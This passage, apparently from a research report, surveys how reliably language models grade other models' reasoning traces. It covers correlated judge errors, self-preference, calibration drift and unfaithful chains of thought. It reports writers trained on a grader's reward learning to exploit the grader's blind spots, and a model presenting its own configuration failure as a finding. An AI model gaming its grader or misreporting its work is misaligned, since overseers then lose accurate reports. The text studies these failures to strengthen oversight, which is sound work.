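Published results suggest that grading has improved since 2023 but has recently improved more slowly than solving. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, models became much better at mathematics, but the best score on Hard2Verify barely rose. This may be because the benchmark is near its ceiling, since its labels must contain some mistakes and its solutions come from 2025 models. GPT-5.4 and the GPT-5.5 model discussed below are both weaker than GPT-6 Astra, which took part in the twelve reviews that missed a mistake in the proof of the Manin constant conjecture.

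*AdvancedMathBench*, which tested the same models as solvers and graders, provides the clearest comparison. Its grading part has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, with expert verdicts and descriptions of the errors.

GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 79% of the valid proofs and caught 73% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but caught only 38% of the invalid ones. The proofs were selected because a smaller model gave different verdicts on them in repeated runs, so both models would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

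GPT-5.5 caught 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% when its explanation also had to agree with the experts'. About a quarter of its catches were therefore partly luck, because it hadn't properly identified what was wrong. A language model compared the explanations, but it had the experts' notes and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

The researchers tested eleven models on solving 31 doctoral-level problems and on grading proofs of them. Models that were better at solving the problems caught more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but also tended to pass fewer valid ones (−0.49), so solving ability had little relation to the overall grading score (0.21). Part of the first correlation may reflect strictness, because a grader that rejects more of both valid and invalid proofs will catch more invalid ones.

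On the full set, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it applied too strict a standard, such as treating a conventional omission as an error. It also passed 112 invalid proofs, 99 of which contained faulty reasoning or a structural problem such as an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5 makes relatively few errors of these kinds in its own proofs, so a model's ability to avoid an error does not ensure that it will detect the same error when grading.

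Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, compared 20 models with human experts. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, which gave 48 solutions to grade on the seven-point scale. Agreement between two experts was 0.76, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between marks more than small ones. No model agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

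The experts were not very consistent either. They gave exactly the same mark to only 58% of the solutions, although 85% of their marks were within a point of each other. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro graded solutions written by people, sorts large disagreements with human graders by whether they concern the severity of an error, the norms for presenting a solution, the rigour of its logic, or credit for a key insight. Only some of these disagreements arise because a grader missed an error. In others, both graders may see the same gap but deduct different numbers of points.

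Ospanov and colleagues improved agreement by having the model defend each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judge how fair each defence was. The model made more attempts for marks still in doubt. This raised the kappa by 26.4% compared with an earlier method, ProofGrader. Here too, judging a specific proposal worked better than grading without one.

Late-2026 models do very well when someone has already divided the task into explicit criteria. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), models read records of AI agents at work and judged whether the agents had met each of 2,586 criteria. Claude Fable 5.1 disagreed with the reference verdict on only 78. But a grader checking a flawed proof has no criteria that specify what to look for, so it must search without knowing where the flaw is or what kind it might be.

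Training for the task itself may close part of the gap. *AdvancedMathBench* trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a relatively small open model, on about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for correct explanations as well as correct verdicts. A proof then passed only if the model approved it in all eight separate runs. On 94 proofs held back from training, the model's balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The training data included other proofs of problems in the same benchmark, so some of this gain may not carry over to problems the grader has never seen.

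## Whether graders make the same mistakes

GPT-5.5 passed 27% of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. Suppose a second grader also passes 27% of them, and a proof is accepted only if both graders pass it. If the graders' mistakes are independent, about 7% of the invalid proofs will be accepted (0.27 × 0.27). If they miss exactly the same proofs, the figure stays at 27%.

How much a majority vote improves on a single grader depends on whether the graders make the same mistakes. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right about a trace with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three always err on the same traces, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as each grader alone. If exactly two graders are wrong whenever any of them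 is, the majority does worse than a single grader. It is wrong on 30% of traces, compared with 20% for each grader.

### The effective number of graders

The usual measure of shared mistakes is the correlation *r* between two graders' errors. It is 0 when one grader's error says nothing about whether the other errs, and 1 when both err on exactly the same traces. If two graders each miss a share *m* of the flawed traces, they both miss a share

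*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 27% and *r* at 0.4, this is 15%, so the second grader removes a little under half of the false passes.

For a panel of *n* graders with the same correlation between every pair, the effective number of graders is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula for the effective number of graders comes from survey sampling. If each grader's errors have variance *v* and any two graders' errors have correlation *r*, the average error of a panel of *n* graders has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. A panel of *k* independent graders would have variance *v*/*k*, and setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the formula. Nine graders with *r* = 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent graders. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so a panel with *r* = 0.5 never counts as more than two.

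| Correlation | 3 graders count as | 9 graders count as | 100 graders count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number of graders doesn't determine how accurate their majority vote is. In the example where mistakes come in pairs, *r* is 0.375 and the three graders are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, yet their vote is less accurate than a single grader's. A particular panel's accuracy has to be measured on labelled traces.

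### Shared errors across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

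These figures don't translate directly into a correlation between graders. Two graders that can only pass or flag a trace always agree when both are wrong, so what matters is how often both are wrong. But a model that would make a mistake itself may also accept it in another model's work. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had chosen the same one.

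Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read written answers. They first measured the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Suppose that two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would agree on about 65% of the questions: 64% where both are right and a little over 1% where both happen to pick the same wrong option. If the two models agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

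Nine judges then decided whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing the reference answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5 7B.

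### Whether stronger models are more alike

Both studies found that more accurate models share more errors. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted rate rises to about 74%, while having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared developer, which added 7, or a shared base architecture, which added 8.

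Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity again rose with accuracy, and differences in question difficulty explained little of the rise.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this pattern. When the key is wrong, two accurate models may both give the right answer, and the analysis then counts their agreement as a shared error. The models also date from 2025 or earlier and were answering questions, not looking for errors in traces. The trend is a reason to expect more shared blind spots as models improve, but it doesn't establish how large the increase is for graders.

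### A panel of nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine models from seven companies make the same mistakes. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each pair was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. On 1,000 items from the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

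The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge, Qwen3 32B, on 71.8%. A simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached 94%. On two other datasets of this kind, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on the main dataset by 1.3 points, because Gemini's errors largely repeated those of other judges. However, a developer needs labelled examples to identify the best judge before replacing the panel with it.

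Weighting the judges' votes hardly helped. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method, as well as weights based on each judge's measured accuracy. The best of the stable methods closed only 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated panel of independent judges. On the main dataset, Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote.

Some of these shared errors may be differences in standards, because many of the items are ambiguous and the models may share a reading of "contradiction" that differs from the annotators'. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. It was equivalent to 2.0 on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers in which judges choose the better of two responses. None of these tasks requires a judge to find a flaw in a long argument, so the errors of trace graders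 could be more or less correlated than these.

More recent models, tested on a different task, seem to share fewer errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,458 cases in which a grader decides whether a research report or coding session by an AI agent meets one explicit requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. The researchers call this overlap surprisingly low and conclude that the models are not interchangeable.

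The overlap between the models' errors is still well above chance. The three models' balanced accuracy suggests that they were wrong on roughly 7% of the research cases and 13% of the coding cases. If "overlap" means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, independent errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. The correlation would then be a little over 0.2, making the three models equivalent to about two independent graders. If it means the share of one model's errors that the other also made, the correlation is nearer 0.1 and the three are equivalent to about 2.5. Some of the overlap may come from mistaken human labels, since a wrong label makes every model that answered correctly look wrong.

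### Different developers, prompts and training data

Choosing graders from different companies reduces shared mistakes only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven companies was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, fewer than the full panel was. Using a different architecture may not prevent shared mistakes either, according to a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues that included models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design.

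Changing the prompt or the sampling settings also had little effect in Kohli's tests. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges with reworded instructions, with the labels in reverse order and with more random sampling. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the number fell to 1.9.

But each of these changes applied to all nine judges at once. The tests therefore show that the correlation doesn't depend on one particular wording, but they don't show whether giving each grader a different task would help. Naik and colleagues' specialised prompts and OSVerify's narrower checks both improved a single model's grading. This suggests that varying what graders look for may help more than varying who made them, although neither study measured the correlation between graders' errors.

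Much less is known about training data. Developers often train models on text written by other models, which could pass on the same mistakes. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a related problem, *preference leakage*, in which a judge gives inflated scores to a model trained on text from the judge or a related model. Most developers don't disclose their training sources, so two models with different names may have been trained on text from the same model. The best available test is to run both graders on labelled traces and count how often they are wrong on the same trace.

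### Repeated votes from one grader

A developer can also ask the same model for several verdicts and take the majority. Whether this helps depends on how often the model is wrong about the trace being graded. The table assumes that the verdicts are independent samples.

| Chance that one run is wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 15 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |
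| 30% | 22% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Taking the majority vote of a grader's repeated verdicts corrects occasional errors, but if the grader is usually wrong about a trace, more votes make the wrong verdict nearly certain.

Peng and colleagues had six models vote repeatedly on a fifth of their benchmark. Accuracy improved modestly on research reports and more on coding sessions, but most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. After that, the results barely changed because, as with DeepSeek's 64 checks, repetition can't correct consistent errors. Three to five runs are a reasonable starting point for a majority vote. Beyond that, using a grader that makes different errors or asking a narrower question would probably help more than additional runs.

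### When a model grades its own work

A model that grades its own trace, or one from a closely related model, may be too lenient for two reasons. It may give higher scores to text in its own style, or it may have learned the same falsehood that led to an error in the trace. Rewriting the trace in a neutral style could reduce the style bias, but the error would remain, and only a grader that hasn't learned the same falsehood would be likely to catch it.

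Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured preference at equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one by another model, once in each order. The bias is

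β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is how often the model chose its own answer in both orders, and ρ₀ is how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Subtracting ρ₀ removes the effect of how consistently the model chooses in general.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43%, for a bias of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%, for a bias of −0.23. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference, although Tech Times reported that more capable models are often more biased.

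These figures rely on two other language models to decide which answers are equally good, and those two agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.66). On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. The study's breakdown by task type is less reliable. It gives one Qwen model a bias of at least 0.34 on each of three types that make up 86% of the requests, which is hard to reconcile with the model's overall bias of 0.12.

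Yang and colleagues reduced the bias of four strongly biased models by an average of 31.5% by having them compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which compares judges' scores with those of other models, found that both the style of the response and the judge's later training affect self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms. But it came back when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly, possibly because judges also favour the content they would have produced themselves.

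A grader that prefers its own answer is sometimes right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics and coding tasks with checkable answers, and found that stronger models preferred their own answers mainly because those answers were better. When a model prefers its own answer to a better one, it may be favoring a familiar style or failing to notice what its answer lacks.

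In a test by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra overlooked its own error. It set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This is a single example, and another model might have misread the failures in the same way.

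The best evidence that graders miss errors they share comes from the experiment in which Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others. The judges saw only the chosen options, so writing style can't explain why they accepted wrong answers. Self-preference and the acceptance of shared errors therefore both exist, but self-preference varies greatly between models and can even reverse, while accepting shared errors is a problem for every grader. None of these studies compares how often a model catches errors in its own traces with how often it catches them in equally difficult traces by other models, which would directly measure its blindness to its own errors.

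### What disagreement can still reveal

Corrada-Emmanuel's alarms remain valid when graders share errors, but they go off less often. Shared errors are a bigger problem for estimates that assume graders err independently. In the experiment with 281 arithmetic traces, slightly more overlap than independence predicts was enough to distort those estimates, and the correlations in Kohli's panel are substantial.

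Disagreement is still useful for deciding which items experts should review. Kohli's panel was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset. About 251 of those errors were among the 681 items where the judges disagreed, so experts who reviewed only these items would see 90% of the panel's mistakes. The other 29 were among the 319 items where all nine judges gave the same label, an error rate of 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Looking for disagreement can't find these errors, but an expert who reviewed 30 of the unanimous items at random would have a 94% chance of finding at least one.

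## Whether a measured error rate holds for new traces

Calibration works only if a grader errs as often on new traces as it did on the ones that experts labelled.

In the earlier example, the grader has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and a fifth of the traces are flawed. Suppose that a newer model writes the next batch. A fifth of its traces are flawed too, but the errors are subtler, and the catch rate falls to 60% without anyone noticing. The grader then flags

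0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28%

of the traces, and the correction formula, which still uses the old rates, gives a flawed share of

(0.28 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 11%.

The developer would conclude that the new model writes about half as many flawed traces as the old one, although the true share is still 20%. Labelling more of the old traces would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Prediction-powered inference would also fail, because it would subtract the old net error of 14 points and give an estimate of 14%.

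Changes in the false alarm rate affect the estimate even more, because most of these traces are sound. If the catch rate stayed at 90% but the false alarm rate rose from 20% to 30%, the estimate would increase by 11 points to 31%. A ten-point change in the catch rate moves it by only 3 points.

### How the reasoning sways the grader

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests whether graders judge an answer differently when they can also read the reasoning behind it. Four models answered 500 questions from each of four datasets, two on general knowledge and two on mathematics. Ten graders then judged whether each answer was correct, once from the answer alone and once with the full reasoning. The graders had to reply "certain" or "uncertain" without reasoning first.

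The table shows how many wrong answers four of the graders marked correct on Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions. The small Qwen3-8B wrote one set of answers and the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the other.

| Grader | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers: answer only | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
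| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B, a weak grader, passed far more wrong answers when it could read the reasoning, whichever model wrote it. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the weak writer's reasoning to find errors, but they also rejected more correct answers, and Claude's false alarm rate rose from 9% to 44%. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every grader. Claude was misled least, but it still passed 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 12% when it saw only the answers.

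These results show how badly calibration can fail. Suppose a developer measures GPT-4o's error rates on Qwen3-8B's traces, where it catches 71% of the wrong answers and rejects 17% of the right ones. On DeepSeek-V3.1's traces it rejects only 8.4% of all answers, so the correction formula gives an error share of −16%, while the true share is 54%. A negative share is impossible, so the developer can at least tell that the estimate is wrong. With Qwen3-8B as the grader, the same procedure gives 15%, which is also far too low but looks plausible.

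The comparison between the two writers needs some caution, because the paper's experiments may not all use the same sample of questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions ranges from 23% to 45% across experiments. The effect of showing the reasoning is more reliable, since each grader judged the same answers with and without it. Graders that reason before giving a verdict might do better.

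A high agreement rate can also hide a grader's failure to catch wrong answers. On GSM8K, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When the same model graded those answers, showing it the reasoning raised its agreement with the truth from 75% to 95%, because it passed almost everything. It caught only 4 of the 30 wrong answers with the reasoning, compared with 18 without it.

Tu and colleagues also tested whether graders respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, and left the answer unchanged. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 49% to 18% when the statements came at the start of the reasoning, but only to 39% when they came at the end. Making the statements false had no consistent further effect. A change in how a model writes can therefore alter a grader's error rates even if the model is right as often as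 before.

### How the instructions change the verdict

Graders often have to apply many criteria at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether a grader applies a rule the same way when it is one of many. Six graders judged 500 exchanges between people and chatbots against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification for how its models should behave. They judged each exchange against every rule separately and against the full set.

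In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this reply for breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but flagged no violations when given all 57 rules.

To measure such conflicts, Liao and colleagues scored "no violation" as 0, "unsure" as ½ and "violation" as 1. A grader is consistent on an exchange if

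verdict on the full set = highest verdict on any single rule.

Graders broke this condition on roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges with two rules, and on 40% to 80% with all 57. For each grader, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a significant change, nearly always towards leniency. The graders had changed their verdicts on individual rules, not just combined them badly. When they had to list a verdict on each rule before judging the full set, the overall verdict almost always matched the list.

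The study measures inconsistency, so it doesn't show which verdict was right. False alarms add up across separate checks, as they do when a grader judges a trace step by step, so some of the apparent leniency with a long list of rules may be correct. Either way, error rates measured with one rule don't carry over to a long list.

Requiring a verdict on each rule made three graders more consistent and two less so. Training worked better. When Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma-4-31B for giving a verdict on the full set of rules that matched its separate verdicts, its inconsistency on new exchanges fell from 71% to 38%. They also left the grader unchanged and had a model rewrite the rules. The two best versions, which stated which rules take priority, made 18% and 21% of the exchanges consistent while making 4% inconsistent. These results are for chatbot replies, but a prompt for grading traces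 can also contain a long list of criteria.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the number of rules. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), graders read explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, GPT-6 Luna gave 84% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and its ratings barely distinguished explanations that would help the requester from those that would not (AUROC 0.62). The AUROC rose to 0.97 when the same model was asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved.

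Overall accuracy may not reveal such changes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared prompts with different amounts of detail, and accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.8%. But the share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81% with the basic prompt to 52% with the longest one. Lenient errors fell from about 330 to 249, while harsh ones tripled from about 76 to 226. Anyone who changed the prompt but kept the old error rates would get a wrong estimate. Training may reduce this sensitivity. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, a model that graded very differently under different prompts performed similarly with all of them after reinforcement learning.

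Giving the grader an answer key changes its error rates too. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested graders on 4,530 answers about solar-cell research, of which 20.4% were correct. A grader with the key estimated that 20.1% were correct. Without the key, the open model Qwen3-14B accepted 46% of the wrong answers and estimated that 48% of all answers were correct, while the smaller Qwen3-8B estimated 62%. Developers often calibrate graders on problems with known answers, so they need to withhold the key during calibration if the grader won't have one in use.

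### When the grader cannot solve the problem

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They measured each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, and also measured how well each grader could solve problems itself.

Harder problems mainly produced more false alarms, while the catch rate showed no clear trend. Graders tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution, so they rejected correct work when their own answer was wrong. In 39% of the false alarms on hard problems, the grader had made such a mistake.

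The catch rate depended on which model had written the solution. Qwen2.5 72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the weak Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Weak models made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models made an early error and then reasoned consistently from it. Replacing the writer with a stronger model can therefore cause an unnoticed fall in the catch rate like the one in the opening example, but larger.

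Graders that were better at solving problems were generally better at grading, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problems. On medium-difficulty problems, balanced accuracy rose almost in line with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%, so choosing a stronger grader hardly helped. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Today's models can easily solve many of the same problems, but harder problems have replaced those.

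*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits a grader's results by the grader's own ability. A large model compared two answers by a smaller one, only one of which had benefited from a user's feedback. The large model preferred the better answer 87.7% of the time on requests where it could have improved the smaller model's answer without the feedback, and 72.2% of the time where it could not. Guessing would score 50%. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Krumdick and colleagues, which found that a grader's performance changes significantly depending on whether it can answer the question itself.

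*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns this idea into a simple model for questions with a single answer. A grader without an answer key solves the problem itself and passes an answer if it matches its own. A grader that solves 90% of the problems rejects 10% of the correct answers, and one that solves half rejects 50%. A grader passes a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so its catch rate can stay high even on hard problems.

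This model explains why difficulty mainly affects false alarms, but not how a catch rate can fall to 17%. It assumes that the grader reaches its own answer independently of the one it is judging, but the experiments by Tu and colleagues show that the writer's reasoning can influence the grader.

Developers therefore need new labels whenever the model writing the traces, the instructions or the mix of problems changes. This is expensive because a grader can at most halve the number of labels needed if it is no more accurate than the model it grades, as Dorner and colleagues proved.

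### When grades become a training reward

Traces can also change because of the grader's own errors. When developers use its grades as a reward in reinforcement learning, the model being trained learns to produce whatever gets a passing grade, including faulty reasoning that the grader wrongly passes.

In the running example, the grader passes 660 of 1,000 traces, and 20 of these are flawed. Suppose training makes the writer produce only traces like those 660. The share of flawed traces falls from 20% to 3%. But the grader misses all the remaining flaws, so its catch rate falls from 90% to zero, and no one could tell this from its verdicts.

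The effect is worse on problems that the writer can't yet solve. If it makes eight attempts and all are flawed, only an attempt whose flaw the grader misses can earn a reward. Training then makes that kind of flaw more common.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with small models on grade-school mathematics. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to write solutions, using rewards from a fixed grader that did not have the reference answers. Wang then checked the trained models' answers to 200 other problems against an answer key. The table shows four of the twelve combinations, before training and after 150 steps.

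| Writer | Grader | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The graders accepted more answers in all eleven combinations where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the twelve. During training, the false pass rate rose from 27% to 86% with the 3B grader and the smaller writer, and from 16% to 47% with the 7B grader.

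As a control, Wang trained both writers with the answer key as the reward. The larger writer improved by about 5 points, so the grades caused its lack of progress under the graders. The smaller writer showed no clear improvement even with correct rewards.

Some of the accepted mistakes were ordinary. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The trained writer worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B grader accepted the answer.

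Graders that were better at the start generally remained more reliable, and within a model family the larger grader had the lower false pass rate. Wang's models are very small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly a leading model's error rates would change. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that larger systems can learn a lot from grades, but DeepSeek kept updating its grader as the proofs changed, while Wang's graders stayed fixed.

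*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that training is robust to wrong rewards. This depends largely on whether the errors follow a pattern. When a grader passes flawed traces at random, the errors tend to average out because no flaw earns more reward than another, but if it always passes the same kind of flaw, the model writing the traces can learn to produce it.

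### Why the same grader cannot test the result

After training, a developer might use the grader that supplied the reward to check whether the writer has improved. The writer's score will almost certainly have risen, because training selected for a higher score. It would rise whether the writer had learned to reason better or had learned what the grader overlooks, so the rise is not evidence for either. In Wang's experiment, the OLMo-2 1B grader would have given a perfect score to a writer that was right 2% of the time.

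In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) call this a circular test and extend the warning to other graders from the same model family. They recommend a separate grader, held-out human labels or a check a program can run.

A separate grader can reveal errors that the first one misses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language models to answer general requests, using graders that scored each response from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. Most of the trained models eventually received the top score from their own grader, while their scores from a separate, stronger model fell. Using larger graders delayed this fall but did not prevent it.

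But a separate grader may share the first one's blind spots. Suppose that two graders each miss 27% of flawed traces and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, as in an earlier example. Among the traces that the first grader misses, the second misses

0.27 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.27) = 56%.

If training leaves only flaws that the first grader misses, the second grader's catch rate falls from 73% to 44%, even though nobody trained the writer against it. Liu and colleagues read the responses themselves and found that training can produce ones that also score well with separate graders without being good.

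Held-out human labels don't depend on any grader's error rates, but the labeled traces have to be written after training. The most useful traces to label are those the grader passed, because these contain the flaws it missed. An expert who reads 59 randomly chosen passed traces and finds no flaw can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all passed traces are flawed. For hard mathematics, at two and a half hours per solution, this would take about 150 hours.

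A small sample is enough to detect a drop as large as the fall from 33% to 2%, since 20 labelled answers from after the fall would probably include at most one correct answer. Detecting smaller declines takes many more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 33% to 25%, experts would need to label about 500 answers from before training and 500 from after it.

The labels also have to stay out of training. If developers repeatedly test versions of the model that writes the traces on the same labelled problems and keep the one that scores best, they are selecting for success on those problems, so the labels have become part of the reward. The final test then needs problems that weren't used to choose a version.

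## Whether a sound trace shows how the answer was reached

Fresh expert labels can show whether a trace is sound, but not why the model gave its answer. Suppose a model reads a multiple-choice question along with a note that a professor favours option B. It writes a correct argument for B and answers B. A perfect grader of arguments would pass this trace. But if the model would have answered C without the note, then the note determined the answer, and the grader can't tell this from the argument.

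A trace can be *valid*, meaning that its steps support its conclusion, without being *faithful* to how the model reached the answer. For a mathematical proof only validity matters, since a theorem follows from a correct argument however the model found it. Monitoring a model's motives requires faithfulness, which a grade for validity doesn't measure.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for a faithful trace. Each step should make a difference to the answer, the answer should depend on the written reasoning, the trace should name every important influence, and the steps should be sound. A grader that judges validity checks only soundness. The paper says soundness isn't strictly required, because a model may really reason badly, but then calls all four requirements jointly necessary. It seems better to leave soundness out, since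 an accurate record of a bad argument is faithful.

One of their examples shows how a correct account can still misdescribe what happened. Researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the description left out the lookup. (Some papers use the word differently: *C²-Faith* tests graders on planted errors and deleted steps, so its "faithfulness" is closer to validity and completeness.)

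### When the trace and the answer disagree

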